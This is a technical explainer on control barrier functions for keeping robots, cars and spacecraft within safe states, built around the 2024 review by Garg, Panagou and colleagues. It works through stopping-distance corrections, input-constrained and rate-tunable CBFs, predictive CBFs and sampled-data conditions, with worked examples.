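# The 2024 review of control barrier functions by Dimitra Panagou and her co-authors

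## What the paper is and how a control barrier function works

A control barrier function (CBF) is a mathematical test for whether a command will keep a robot or vehicle inside a set of safe states. Engineers mostly use it to filter commands from an existing controller, changing only those that fail the test. The test is hard to apply to real machines because they have limited brakes and motors and nobody can model them exactly. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (Garg, Usevitch and colleagues, 2024) collects one research group's methods for dealing with these problems.

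The paper appeared in *Annual Reviews in Control* (volume 57, article 100945) and was published online on 12 March 2024. Its seven authors are Kunal Garg, James Usevitch, Joseph Breeden, Mitchell Black, Devansh Agrawal, Hardik Parwana and Dimitra Panagou. Panagou, the corresponding author, heads the University of Michigan laboratory where the other six did their doctoral work. She studies planning and control for groups of robots and vehicles, and the Automotive Research Center's profile lists her as Professor of Robotics since 2026 and Associate Professor of Aerospace Engineering. According to the laboratory's page for the paper, Garg and Usevitch finished their doctoral work there in 2021 and Black in 2023. All three had left Michigan by the time the paper came out: Garg for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Usevitch for Brigham Young University and Black for Toyota's North American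 research arm.

Panagou and her co-authors call the paper a tutorial on some of their own work, not a thorough literature survey. They describe their reference list as "vastly incomplete" and refer readers who want a wider view to other reviews, including *Control Barrier Functions* by Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019). The group therefore chose both the methods the paper covers and the rival methods it compares them with.

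### The safety condition

The theory starts from a model of the machine:

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

Here x is the state, a list of numbers such as position and velocity, and u is the input, the command the controller chooses. The term f(x) describes how the state changes when u is zero, and g(x) describes how strongly the input affects the state. The input must lie in a set U, which represents limits such as maximum braking.

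A designer expresses the safety requirement as a function h of the state. The safe set contains every state with h(x) ≥ 0, and its boundary is where h(x) = 0. (Garg and colleagues use this sign convention in their definitions and the opposite one in several later sections; replacing h with −h converts between them.) The aim is forward invariance, meaning that a system that starts in the safe set never leaves it.

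The function h is a CBF if, at every safe state, at least one allowed input u satisfies

∇h(x) · [f(x) + g(x)u] ≥ −α(h(x))

By the chain rule, the left side is dh/dt, the rate at which h changes as the machine moves. On the right, α is a class-K function, which means it is strictly increasing and α(0) = 0. Simple choices are α(h) = h and α(h) = 2h.

If the controller always picks an input that satisfies this inequality, the state cannot cross the boundary. On the boundary h is zero, so the right side is also zero and h cannot decrease. Inside the set h may decrease, but the maximum rate shrinks as the state approaches the boundary. If α(h) = γh for some positive constant γ, the inequality implies h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), which never becomes negative. The formal theorem also requires that the input not change too abruptly as the state changes (Lipschitz continuity) and, in the version of Ames and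 colleagues, that the gradient of h not vanish on the boundary.

In the 1940s, long before CBFs, Nagumo proved that a system without inputs stays in such a set exactly when dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere on the boundary. Some later conditions for controlled systems required dh/dt ≥ 0 throughout the set, which is safe but stops the system from ever moving closer to the boundary. The term −α(h) removes that restriction. The resulting CBF condition rules out very little. Ames and colleagues report that if the safe set is closed and bounded, and some controller can keep the system in it, then h satisfies the condition for some α. They also require the inequality to hold outside the safe set. If noise pushes the state out, h is negative, so −α(h) is positive and h has to rise until the state returns.

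To apply the condition, a computer solves a small optimization problem at each control step. Given a desired input u_des, it finds the u in U that

minimizes ‖u − u_des‖² subject to ∇h(x) · [f(x) + g(x)u] ≥ −α(h(x))

The current state x is known, so the safety constraint is linear in u. If the limits on u are also linear, finding the input nearest the desired one that satisfies all the constraints is a quadratic program (QP), which computers solve quickly. A desired input that already satisfies them is left unchanged. The QP is feasible if at least one input satisfies all its constraints, and for a single safety constraint, a true CBF guarantees this at every safe state.

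Garg and colleagues' general form also has a constraint for the task, based on a control Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the goal that the controller is meant to reduce. A slack variable lets the controller make less progress than this constraint requires, with a penalty for the shortfall, but the safety constraint has no slack.

### A robot and a wall

Suppose a robot moves along a line toward or away from a wall, p is its distance from the wall, and the controller sets its velocity directly, so dp/dt = u. Let h = p and α(h) = h. Then dh/dt = u, and the CBF condition becomes u ≥ −p. If the robot is at p = 2 and the desired velocity is −3, the QP changes it to −2. At p = 4, the QP would leave −3 unchanged.

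If the desired velocity stays at −3, the robot's distance from p = 2 onward follows p(t) = 2e^(−t), so the robot keeps slowing down and never reaches the wall. The choice of α sets how late the filter acts. With α(h) = 2h, the filter would start to act at p = 1.5 instead of p = 3, and the robot would approach the wall faster.

In this example, h = p is a CBF because u = 0 satisfies the condition at every p ≥ 0. The case is easy because it assumes direct control of velocity. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021) point out in *Backup Control Barrier Functions* that this amounts to unlimited actuator power, since changing velocity instantly takes infinite force. They expect the simplification to work for slow machines and to fail in general for fast ones.

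Now let the input be acceleration, with |u| ≤ 1. The state is the pair (p, v), with dp/dt = v and dv/dt = u. A robot that approaches the wall at speed s and brakes as hard as it can covers s²/2 before it stops. From p = 2, it can stop in time only if its speed is 2 or less. At speed 3 it needs 4.5 units, so it hits the wall at about 2.2 even at full braking. Yet h = 2 when it starts braking, which is well within the constraint p ≥ 0.

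The CBF condition with h = p does not help, because dh/dt = v does not contain the input u. The condition is v ≥ −p, and no choice of u can change whether it holds at a given state. It can hold even when a collision is already unavoidable. For example, p = 4 and v = −3 satisfy the condition because −3 ≥ −4, but the robot needs 4.5 units to stop.

So h = p is only a candidate CBF, a constraint function that nobody has shown to meet the CBF condition under the real input limits. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction between a "CBF candidate" and a "valid CBF". In *Braking within Barriers*, Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar (2025) apply the distinction to sets. They call the states that the user wants to allow the constraint set, and warn that there may be no controller that can keep the system inside this set from every starting state in it.

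In the wall example, h can be fixed by subtracting the stopping distance, as Chen and colleagues do in an equivalent example. The new h is p − v²/2 when the robot is approaching the wall and p otherwise. At p = 2, it is 0 for an approach speed of 2 and −2.5 for a speed of 3. During an approach, its rate of change is v(1 − u), which is zero under full braking (u = 1). Some allowed input therefore always satisfies the condition, so the new h is a valid CBF. The new safe set is smaller, but it leaves out only states from which the robot would crash anyway. The same limit can be written as v ≥ −√(2p), and *Analytical Construction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Simultaneous State and Input Constraints* (2024) uses this stopping-distance argument to explain the square roots in its barrier functions.

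### Relative degree and higher-order CBFs

The relative degree of h is the number of times one has to differentiate it along the motion before the input appears. For h = p, it is one when the robot's input is velocity and two when the input is acceleration. Degree two is common because safety requirements often concern position, while motors and brakes produce forces. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (Xiao and Belta, 2019) gives the example of a car that must keep its distance from the car ahead. The first derivative of the gap is the difference between the two speeds, so the follower's acceleration appears only in the second derivative.

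Their solution is the higher-order CBF, which builds a chain of functions. For relative degree two the chain is

ψ0 = h

ψ1 = dψ0/dt + α1(ψ0)

and the QP enforces dψ1/dt + α2(ψ1) ≥ 0, an inequality that does contain u. For a higher relative degree the chain continues in the same way until the input appears. The proof of safety works backward along it. The enforced inequality is an ordinary CBF condition for ψ1, so ψ1 stays nonnegative. But ψ1 ≥ 0 means dψ0/dt ≥ −α1(ψ0), which is the same kind of condition for ψ0, so h stays nonnegative as well.

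The guarantee holds only if the system starts in a state where both ψ0 ≥ 0 and ψ1 ≥ 0. A robot that starts at the wall while moving into it has a negative ψ1 whatever α1 the designer picks.

A higher-order chain brings the input into the condition but does not ensure that the actuators can deliver what the condition requires. If both α functions are the identity for the earlier robot with acceleration input, then ψ1 = v + p, and the enforced inequality becomes u ≥ −2v − p. At p = 2 and v = −1, it requires u ≥ 0, which the robot can easily meet. At p = 2 and v = −2, it requires u ≥ 2, twice the maximum braking input. The QP has no solution there, even though full braking would bring the robot to rest exactly at the wall.

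A gentler choice, α1(h) = h/2, avoids this failure at p = 2, but only by excluding approach speeds between 1 and 2, which are all safe. Excluding safe states or actions is called conservatism. The gentler choice still fails beyond p = 4, where some states in its set require more than full braking. Choosing α1(h) = √(2h) gives ψ1 = v + √(2p), which reproduces the stopping-distance limit and never requires more than u = 1.

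When inputs are limited, the α functions determine whether a higher-order CBF is valid. Xiao and Belta simulated cruise control with square-root, linear and quadratic functions and found that the results depended strongly on the choice. They proposed scaling the functions down to reduce conflicts with the input limits. Garg and colleagues explain that choosing these functions is a matter of tuning the controller when inputs are unlimited, but that under input limits the functions determine the size and shape of the set the controller can protect. They found earlier work unclear about how to choose the functions.

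The chain can also fail even without actuator limits. In some systems, the factor that multiplies u in the last inequality is zero at certain states, so the controller has no influence on the inequality there. *Rectified Control Barrier Functions for High-Order Safety Constraints* (2024) describes such constraints as having only a "weak" relative degree and notes that they are often not higher-order CBFs. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) contains an example in which no choice of α1 and α2 works. In that system, no barrier function can both keep the output within the desired margin and satisfy the higher-order definition.

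### The difficulties that the authors name

Garg and colleagues begin with the problem of finding a valid CBF for an arbitrary system. Designers usually know the constraint they care about, but not which part of it a controller can maintain. For the robot and the wall, a line of algebra gives the answer. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the standard tool for general nonlinear systems is a partial differential equation, but the computation needed to solve it grows so fast that it typically cannot handle more than four state variables. In 2025, Gacsi and colleagues still called finding a valid CBF difficult, especially with input constraints. High relative degree makes it even harder, because the limited input then acts on h only through intermediate quantities such as velocity.

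The review also lists uncertainty as a difficulty. The condition relies on f and g, which are only models. If the robot's brakes deliver 0.8 instead of 1, stopping from speed 2 takes 2.5 units of distance instead of 2, and a state the designer considered barely safe ends in a collision. Panagou and her co-authors look to robust control, adaptation and learning for CBFs that allow for such errors.

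They also point out that the inputs are optimal only for the present instant, which control engineers often call myopic. The QP finds the smallest change to the current command and ignores the later effects of that change. A robot may therefore keep its speed until it has to brake hard, when a slight correction earlier would have been enough. In their view, this leaves open under what conditions such a controller is optimal over a whole trajectory, and whether its QP will continue to have a solution.

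## Staying safe with limited actuators

In the example of the robot and the wall, subtracting the stopping distance from h gave a valid CBF despite the limited brakes. Garg and colleagues extend that correction to other constraints of relative degree two. They also present a procedure for constraints to which the correction does not apply, and a method that changes α while the machine is running.

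### Generalizing the stopping distance

The general correction comes from Breeden and Panagou (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions under High Relative Degree and Input Constraints*. They assume that the actuators can always push h upward with at least some constant strength a > 0. More exactly, at every safe state some allowed input must make d²h/dt² at least a. For the robot and the wall, a is the maximum braking. They then replace h with

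H = h + (dh/dt)|dh/dt|/(2a)

If the robot approaches at speed s, then dh/dt = −s and H = h − s²/(2a), which is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. With a = 1, this is the function p − v²/2 from the earlier example.

Differentiating H shows why it is a valid CBF:

dH/dt = dh/dt + |dh/dt|(d²h/dt²)/a

During an approach, the right side equals s[(d²h/dt²)/a − 1]. This is nonnegative whenever d²h/dt² ≥ a, which some allowed input achieves by assumption. The controller can therefore always keep H from decreasing, so it can meet the CBF condition for any α.

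When the robot moves away from the wall, the second term of H is positive, so H is larger than h. H can then be positive even on the wrong side of the wall, if the robot is returning fast enough. Breeden and Panagou therefore keep the robot in the set of states where both h and H are nonnegative. The robot cannot leave this set by crossing h = 0, because it would have to be moving toward the wall there, and H would already be negative.

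A designer can compute the largest usable a in advance by finding the safe state where the actuators have the least effect. To handle bounded disturbances, such as forces missing from the model, the designer lowers a to allow for the worst disturbance and replaces dh/dt with the fastest approach to the safety boundary that the disturbance could cause. If a is then not positive, this version of the method does not apply.

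A constant a can also be very conservative, since the worst state sets the limit everywhere. In a second version, which is the one Garg and colleagues present, the guaranteed push a(h) depends on the distance from the boundary. Integrating it from 0 to h gives A(h). If h is a distance, A(h) is the energy per unit of mass that the actuators can remove before the machine reaches the boundary. The new H is the solution of

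A(H) = A(h) + (dh/dt)|dh/dt|/2

During an approach, the right side equals A(h) − s²/2, so H is nonnegative exactly when the actuators can remove all the kinetic energy in time. If a is constant, then A(h) = ah and the equation reduces to the first formula.

Garg and colleagues apply this to a spacecraft that must stay at least 476 km from the center of an asteroid. Their figures imply that gravity pulls the spacecraft inward at about 0.28 m/s² at that radius and a quarter as strongly at twice the radius. Suppose the thrusters can provide 0.3 m/s² of acceleration and there are no disturbances. At the minimum radius, only about 0.024 m/s² is left for braking. If the designer assumes this value everywhere, the maximum safe approach speed at 476 km above the minimum radius is about 150 m/s. Using a(h), which accounts for weaker gravity farther out, raises that speed to about 390 m/s.

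The same reasoning explains a weakness of exponential CBFs, which are higher-order CBFs whose α functions are all linear. With α1(h) = kh, the robot at distance p from the wall may approach at speeds up to kp. At that speed, the condition requires braking of k²p, which grows without limit as p increases. Garg and colleagues conclude that when actuators are limited, exponential CBFs can be used only if the safe set is bounded. In Breeden and Panagou's construction with constant a, the highest allowed speed is √(2ap), which requires the same braking, a, at every distance.

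In the notation of higher-order CBFs, their method amounts to choosing α1(h) = √(2A(h)). Garg and colleagues remark that this choice would be hard to find without the energy calculation. It also violates an assumption in Xiao and Belta's theory, because the slope of the square root is infinite at zero.

The construction produces an H that works with every α, which is more than safety requires. Garg and colleagues suggest that relaxing this requirement might let the method cover more systems. Many systems still fail to meet the conditions of any existing method, and the review lists finding CBFs for them as an open problem.

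For some of these systems, simulation can replace the formula. Breeden and Panagou's third version simulates an evasive maneuver, supplied by the designer, from the current state and sets H to the lowest value of h along the trajectory. It also works for relative degrees above two. *Prediction-Based Control Barrier Functions for Input-Constrained Safety Critical Systems* (2024) uses a related idea. Its definition requires a controller that respects the input limits and brings dh/dt to zero in finite time from every state in the set.

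### Input-constrained CBFs

Agrawal and Panagou (2021), in *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions*, need neither relative degree two nor a formula for the stopping distance. They shrink the safe set step by step until a controller can keep the system inside what remains. Starting from b0 = h, they define

b1 = the minimum, over all u in U, of db0/dt + α0(b0)

b2 = the minimum, over all u in U, of db1/dt + α1(b1)

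and so on up to bN, where the designer chooses N and the α functions.

Taking the minimum means assuming the worst allowed input. If h = 0 and b1 ≥ 0 at some state, no allowed input can make h decrease there. A system that starts with both functions nonnegative therefore keeps h nonnegative as long as its controller keeps b1 nonnegative. If no controller can do that, the designer applies the same step to b1.

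The inner safe set C* consists of the states where all the functions b0, b1, ..., bN are nonnegative. One condition remains to be checked: at every state in C*, at least one allowed input must satisfy

dbN/dt ≥ −αN(bN)

If it holds, bN is an input-constrained CBF, and any controller that always satisfies the inequality and varies smoothly enough with the state keeps the system in C*. The QP's only safety constraint is the one for bN, so solving it takes about as much computation as an ordinary CBF controller.

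Agrawal and Panagou use the system dx/dt = x + u, with |u| ≤ 1 and the requirement x ≤ 2, to show that it can be impossible to keep a system inside its safe set. At x = 2, x keeps growing even when u = −1. A controller can keep x ≤ 2 only if the system starts at x ≤ 1.

How well their procedure finds this limit depends on α0. With h = 2 − x and α0(h) = 2h, the first step gives b1 = 3 − 3x, which is nonnegative exactly when x ≤ 1. With α0(h) = h, the limit is 0.5, which is safe but conservative. With α0(h) = 3h, the limit is 1.25, and the final check fails because x still grows there. A second step with α1(b) = 8b brings the limit back to 1.

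Higher-order CBFs are a special case of this construction. If h has relative degree two, dh/dt does not depend on u, so taking the minimum over u changes nothing and b1 equals ψ1 from the higher-order chain. The construction can continue past the point where that chain stops, and it can handle systems whose relative degree differs from state to state.

Agrawal and Panagou tested it on cruise control, and the review repeats the result. A car follows another that drives at a constant speed. The following car may accelerate up to 24 m/s, but its distance d from the lead car in meters must be at least 1.8 times its own speed v in meters per second, so h = d − 1.8v. It can brake at no more than 0.25 g, or about 2.45 m/s².

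Because h contains the speed, its relative degree is one, so the only difficulty is the braking limit. Full braking lowers the required distance by 1.8 × 2.45, or about 4.4 meters, each second. If the car is closing in faster than 4.4 m/s when h reaches zero, the actual distance shrinks faster than the required distance (ignoring drag), and the car leaves the safe set.

The authors chose N = 2 and used α0(h) = 4h, α1(h) = 7√h and α2(h) = 2h, which they say they picked arbitrarily. A standard CBF controller started braking at 5.0 seconds, reached the braking limit at 5.9 seconds and left the safe set. The new controller started braking at 2.9 seconds and stayed safe. However, the standard controller's QP did not include the braking limit, and the authors clipped its commands to the allowed range. The test therefore shows what can happen when a designer ignores the limit, but not how the new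 controller compares with others that account for it.

Agrawal and Panagou did the final check numerically, using an optimizer to search C* for the state where the condition came closest to failing. The smallest margin it found was 2.33, which is above zero. But the optimization problem is in general nonconvex, so a standard solver can stop at a local minimum and miss a worse state. Garg and colleagues therefore describe the condition as only approximately verified.

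In a second simulation, a 1,000 kg spacecraft with at most 250 newtons of thrust approached a rotating target from 100 meters away to 3 meters away. It had to stay within a cone of 10 degrees around the docking axis. The controller again used N = 2 and kept the spacecraft inside the cone throughout.

Designers still have to find N and the α functions by trial and error. In 2021 Agrawal and Panagou named an efficient automated search as future work, along with tests of how noise and modeling errors affect the controller. Three years later, Garg and colleagues wrote that they were still working on a systematic way to construct input-constrained CBFs.

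### Changing α during operation

In the docking simulation, the QP could increase the coefficient of α2, with a penalty for doing so. In *Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (2023), Parwana and Panagou build a general method around such adjustments. In the method's simplest form, α(h) = νh, where the coefficient ν changes over time.

This can help the robot with acceleration input, for example. With both coefficients in its higher-order chain equal to 1, the condition at p = 2 and v = −1.9 requires u ≥ 1.8, which is more than the brakes can deliver, although the robot could still stop in time. Raising the second coefficient to 9 lowers the requirement to u ≥ 1, which full braking satisfies.

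A larger coefficient makes the condition easier to satisfy at the current state, but it also lets the machine approach the boundary faster, which may require harder braking later.

An ordinary CBF needs one α that works for every safe state. A rate-tunable CBF only requires that, for each safe starting state, there are some initial parameters for which an allowed input satisfies the condition at all later times. Parwana and Panagou prove that safety is possible exactly when compatible rate-tunable CBFs exist, provided that all safe trajectories stay in a bounded region. The theorem does not include a method for updating the parameters.

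For that, they propose an algorithm that runs at every control step:

1. Solve the QP with the current parameters and apply the input.
2. Use the model to predict the next state.
3. Calculate how large each coefficient must be at that state for an allowed input to exist.
4. Set each coefficient to the value the designer prefers, or to a higher one if step 3 requires it.

The designer's preferred values can come from any rule, including a rough heuristic. Parwana and Panagou call their methods "suboptimal and heuristic". The algorithm predicts only one step ahead, and they leave updates based on longer predictions to future work.

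They also tested the method on cruise control, with a leader that slows down during the first 10 seconds. The follower weighs 1,650 kg and starts 100 meters behind at 20 m/s, while the leader starts at 10 m/s. The follower's target speed is 24 m/s, but it must stay at least 10 meters away, and its braking force is limited to 0.4 times its weight. The QP became infeasible before the end of the 50-second run when the parameters were fixed. With adaptation, it stayed feasible throughout, and the follower closed to the minimum distance and held it. Only one coefficient changed, rising from 0.7 as the brakes neared their limit and later returning to that value.

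Both controllers started with the same parameters, so a better choice of fixed parameters might also have worked. Parwana and Panagou conclude only that feasibility depends heavily on the parameters and that adaptation can help.

In another simulation, a vehicle drove through a shrinking gap between two others. Adapting the controller's parameters, rather than keeping them fixed, kept the controller feasible for longer and let the vehicle start from a wider range of positions without the controller failing.

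Later work has tried to learn the adjustments. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, cites two 2025 conference papers that he wrote with Panagou and others. One adapts the parameters of input-constrained CBFs online and accounts for the learned model's uncertainty. The other applies learned adaptation to a quadplane, an aircraft that takes off vertically. Arslan and Atanasov (2026), who are outside the group, write in *Control Barrier Corridors* that the performance of CBF filters depends significantly on α, which limits how fast h may fall, and that adapting this rate online can make the filters less conservative.

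### Kim's critique

In a 2026 tutorial, Taekyung Kim of Michigan's robotics department objects that many roboticists choose h from the geometry of the obstacles and claim safety without checking the CBF condition under the real input limits. They have then shown only that the system is safe if some controller can keep it safe.

Kim also questions the systems that researchers use in demonstrations. He calls a system passively safe if it stays in the safe set when the input is zero. The simplest examples have no drift, meaning that f(x) = 0 and the state changes only in response to the input. One example is a robot with direct control of its velocity, which stops as soon as the command is zero. Another is a robot arm modeled with joint velocities as the input. Avoiding fixed obstacles is easy for both, with or without a CBF.

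Kim ran 100 random trials for each setting in a 10-by-10-meter space with 10 round obstacles. As a baseline, he used a naive rule that only required the robot to be clear of obstacles one or two time steps later, at most 0.02 seconds ahead. The velocity-controlled robot and the arm never collided with either the CBF controller or the naive rule. An acceleration-controlled robot using the naive rule collided in 87 to 93% of trials.

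With that last robot, the CBF controller's results depended on the α functions, which Kim made linear with equal coefficients. With coefficients of 1 or 2, the robot never collided and the QP always had a solution. With coefficients of 3, it never collided at a top speed of 1 m/s but collided in 31% of trials at 2 m/s. With coefficients of 5, the collision rate reached 82% at one speed. Kim adds that a setting without collisions may still be invalid, because the trials may have missed the states where it fails.

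The methods in the review differ considerably by Kim's first standard. Breeden and Panagou prove that their H is valid under stated assumptions about the actuators. The cruise-control example for input-constrained CBFs relies on an approximate numerical check. In the rate-tunable run, the QP stayed feasible from one starting state, which is much weaker evidence.

The review's examples also differ in whether doing nothing is safe. Several use unicycles, a robot model whose inputs are forward speed and turning rate. Unicycles have no drift, so they can avoid fixed obstacles by stopping. In one example, two unicycles have to trade places by a deadline without colliding. Both could stay safe by standing still, so the difficulty is meeting the deadline. The test of sampled control also uses unicycles, which limits it as evidence about machines with momentum, since those can't stop instantly. Moving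 obstacles are harder to avoid even for robots without drift, because h can fall while the robot stands still. Kim notes that safety then depends on how fast the obstacles move and whether the robot can get out of the way.

The cars and satellites do have drift. With zero input, a car faster than its leader keeps closing in, slowed only slightly by drag, and a satellite continues along its orbit even if debris lies ahead. Those tests therefore better show whether a controller can prevent a collision. But both cruise-control comparisons rest on a single simulated scenario, and Kim points out that even a million successful trials would not prove that a set is forward invariant.

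## Deadlines, looking ahead and sampled control

The controllers described so far have no deadline for reaching a goal. They also choose each input from the current state alone, and they are proven safe only if they update the input continuously. Garg and colleagues present a method for each of these problems.

### Reaching a goal on time

A standard control Lyapunov function V, which measures distance from the goal, satisfies dV/dt ≤ −kV. This makes V shrink exponentially, so it gets close to zero but may never reach it. To guarantee arrival within a fixed time, Garg and colleagues use a different condition:

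dV/dt ≤ −α1V^γ1 − α2V^γ2 + δ1V

Here γ1 = 1 + 1/μ and γ2 = 1 − 1/μ for some μ > 1, and α1 and α2 are positive numbers, not class-K functions. The α1 term dominates far from the goal and limits the time needed to reach it, however far away the system starts. The α2 term dominates near the goal and makes V reach zero.

Substituting z = V^(1/μ) makes the travel time easy to calculate, because the condition becomes

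dz/dt ≤ −(α1z² − δ1z + α2)/μ

With δ1 = 0, integrating from infinitely large z down to zero gives a travel time of at most μπ/(2√(α1α2)). Setting α1 = α2 = μπ/(2T) makes this bound equal to T. A negative δ1 makes z fall faster, so the system arrives within T whenever δ1 ≤ 0, however far away it starts.

Limited actuators cannot always achieve this. Suppose a robot with a top speed of 1 is 4 units from its goal and has 10 seconds to get there. Let V be the distance to the goal and μ = 2. Without the δ1 term, the condition requires a speed of 3.14, even though the robot could arrive in 4 seconds at its top speed. Setting δ1 to about 0.54 lowers the required speed to 1, which the robot can reach.

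A larger δ1 weakens the guarantee. With δ1 fixed at 0.54, the bound on the arrival time rises from 10 seconds to about 32. If δ1 reaches 2√(α1α2), which is 0.63 here, z can stop falling before it reaches zero, and the guarantee then covers only starting points close enough to the goal. Garg and colleagues report that this set of starting points grows if the actuators are stronger or the deadline is later.

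Their QP solves for δ1 along with the input and penalizes positive values of δ1. It also solves for the coefficient δ2 in the safety constraint dh/dt ≥ −δ2h, so α is adjusted during operation, as in rate-tunable CBFs. Under further conditions, the QP is always feasible and the system stays safe and arrives on time, but only if it starts in a region that depends on the largest δ1 the QP uses. A designer therefore needs a bound on δ1 before relying on the deadline.

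Such deadlines can connect a slow planner to a fast controller. The planner in Garg and colleagues' example uses model predictive control (MPC), which optimizes a sequence of future inputs over a limited horizon and repeats this at regular intervals. If the machine is too far from the planned waypoint at the next update, the planner's optimization may have no solution. The fixed-time controller brings the machine close enough before that update, and the planner chooses only waypoints that the controller can reach in time.

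Garg and colleagues simulated this arrangement on a Segway that had to return to its starting position while balancing. The planner ran at 5 Hz and the controller at 10 kHz, so the controller had 0.2 seconds, or 2,000 steps, to reach each target set, and it did so every time. In a comparison run, a controller with ordinary exponential convergence missed the first target set, and the planner's problem became infeasible at the next update.

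### The bird's eye CBF

In *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Online Safety Critical Control*, Breeden and Panagou (2022) built a prediction into the CBF itself to make CBF controllers less myopic. The review renames their method the "bird's eye" CBF, because other researchers use "predictive CBF" for methods that rely on a backup controller.

The method starts from a nominal input, which can come from any controller and need not be safe. At each step, the computer predicts the path the system would follow under that input over a fixed horizon. It then calculates

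H = h_min + β(R − t)

Here h_min is the lowest value of h on the predicted path, and R is the time when the path first leaves the safe set. If the path stays safe, R is instead the time when h is lowest. The increasing function β, with β(0) = 0, turns the remaining time into an allowance. A state can have H ≥ 0 even if the predicted path is unsafe, as long as there is enough time left to change it.

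As long as the system follows the nominal input, its predicted path stays the same. If the lowest point lies inside the horizon, h_min and R are therefore constant, but the allowance shrinks as R approaches. Eventually the nominal input violates the CBF condition dH/dt ≥ −α(H), and the QP must return a different one. Computing it requires the effect of a small change in the current input on h_min and R. This effect is linear in the input, so the problem is still a QP. Its only variable is the current input, whereas MPC has to optimize the inputs for the whole horizon.

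Breeden and Panagou tested the bird's eye CBF on two cars approaching an intersection. Each car stayed in its lane and had a preferred speed, and a single controller set both accelerations. An exponential CBF made both cars brake to a stop, so neither got through. The bird's eye CBF slowed one car and sped up the other, and both passed, much as they did under nonlinear MPC.

The exponential CBF makes both cars brake because it pushes each one away from the other's current position, whereas the bird's eye CBF increases their separation at the moment when they would be closest.

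In the review's version of the test, each control step took an average of 0.0011 seconds with the exponential CBF, 0.0061 seconds with the bird's eye CBF and 0.40 seconds with MPC. The bird's eye CBF was about 65 times as fast as MPC, compared with about 20 times in the 2022 paper, which used a slower computer. The authors say that all three programs could probably be optimized further, so the exact ratio means little.

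The second test involved a satellite in low Earth orbit that had to stay at least 1 km from a piece of debris with a known orbit. Without control, the satellite would have been within that distance for only 0.14 seconds, which implies a relative speed of about 14 km/s. The bird's eye controller made a small correction 367 seconds into the simulation, as soon as the predicted violation entered its horizon. The exponential CBF acted much later and needed more than ten times as much thrust. The authors did not run MPC on this problem because catching such a short violation over the same horizon would take more than 10,000 time samples.

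An early correction works well here because a small change in orbit has time to grow into a large change in position. The test does not include errors in the predicted orbits, which would also grow over time.

The theorem behind the method assumes unlimited inputs. A designer can tune β so that the controller stays within input limits in simulation, but there is no proof that it always will. The theorem also assumes that H varies continuously and that the time at which h is lowest changes smoothly with the state. The review calls the method ongoing work and meeting these regularity conditions "a nontrivial challenge".

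Breeden's doctoral dissertation, *Constrained Control and Online Safety Filtering for Autonomous Space Systems* (2024), identifies further problems. If the path passes several obstacles, the time when h is lowest can jump from one obstacle to another, and H can jump with it. The original paper included an assumption meant to keep H nonnegative after such a jump. Breeden found that the assumption was redundant, because the theorem already rules out jumps, and that it would have been insufficient if jumps were allowed.

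He also found that the controller may brake instead of steering around an obstacle if the horizon ends before the path reaches its lowest value of h. The method therefore suits small obstacles better than long walls, where it behaves more like an ordinary CBF.

Safari and Hoagg (2026), in *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control*, object that when the prediction uses a fixed nominal controller, that controller determines which states count as safe. They add that the optimization may still have no solution within the input limits. Their method adjusts the planned inputs while the system is running. The predicted path must stay safe and end in a backup set, a region where a known controller can keep the system safe.

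The computer can also shorten the prediction window. If it finds no better plan, the machine can keep following the old one as the window shrinks and still end up in the backup set. Safari and Hoagg prove that their optimization always has a solution, even with limited inputs, as long as a backup set is known. The bird's eye CBF needs no backup set but lacks this guarantee.

They compared their controller with nonlinear MPC and two CBF filters in 100 trials of a ground robot moving through a crowded space. Theirs had no safety violations, reached the goal most often and took the least computation time.

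### Control between samples

Digital controllers measure the state at intervals and usually hold the input constant in between (a zero-order hold). Breeden writes that factory robots may update their inputs 100 times per second or more, while spacecraft, whose radiation-hardened computers are slow, are more likely to do so 1 to 10 times per second. Singletary, Chen and Ames (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays*, point out that the usual guarantee relies on computing and applying the input continuously.

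The earlier system dx/dt = x + u, with |u| ≤ 1, shows how sampling can make a controller unsafe. Once x exceeds 1, no allowed input can stop it from growing, so let h = 1 − x and α(h) = 10h. Suppose the controller measures x = 0.9 and holds its input for 0.1 seconds, until the next sample. The CBF condition allows dx/dt to be as high as 1 at the moment of measurement, which corresponds to u = 0.1. If dx/dt stayed at 1, x would reach exactly 1 at the next sample, but dx/dt increases with x, so x reaches 1.005 and the controller can no longer bring it back.

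Checking only that the system will be safe at the next sample is not enough, because it can leave the safe set and return between samples.

Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, derive a condition that prevents both failures. Let T now be the time between samples, and let η ≥ 0 be the fastest rate at which dh/dt can fall during that time. If h_k and (dh/dt)_k are the values at a sample, then τ seconds later

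h ≥ h_k + τ(dh/dt)_k − ητ²/2

The last term is the most that h can lose because dh/dt falls. To compensate, the controller must satisfy a stricter condition at each sample:

dh/dt ≥ −(γ/T)h + Tη/2

where the designer picks γ between 0 and 1 (it can equal 1 but not 0). Substituting this into the previous inequality gives

h ≥ (1 − γτ/T)h_k + ητ(T − τ)/2

Neither term on the right can be negative between one sample and the next, so h stays nonnegative throughout.

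In the example, η is about 2.1 at x = 0.9. With γ = 1, the new condition lowers the largest allowed input from 0.1 to about −0.005, and x reaches only 0.994. At x = 0.994, the condition requires h to rise faster than it can even with u = −1. The condition is therefore infeasible, although u = −1 would keep x below 1. This can happen because the condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary.

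Breeden and colleagues prove that the condition is always feasible if the actuators have some force to spare near the boundary and T is short enough. If the limit in the example were x ≤ 0.8, full input could raise h at a rate of 0.2 on the boundary. The condition would require only about 0.1 there, so the controller could always meet it.

The correction also keeps the system slightly away from the boundary. The condition forbids any decrease in h once h falls to

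T²η/(2γ)

which the authors call the physical margin. Sampling ten times as often makes it about 100 times smaller. An earlier method, from work on robotic grasping, instead keeps the original CBF condition true at every moment between samples. It uses a bound on how far the state can move, and that bound grows exponentially with T.

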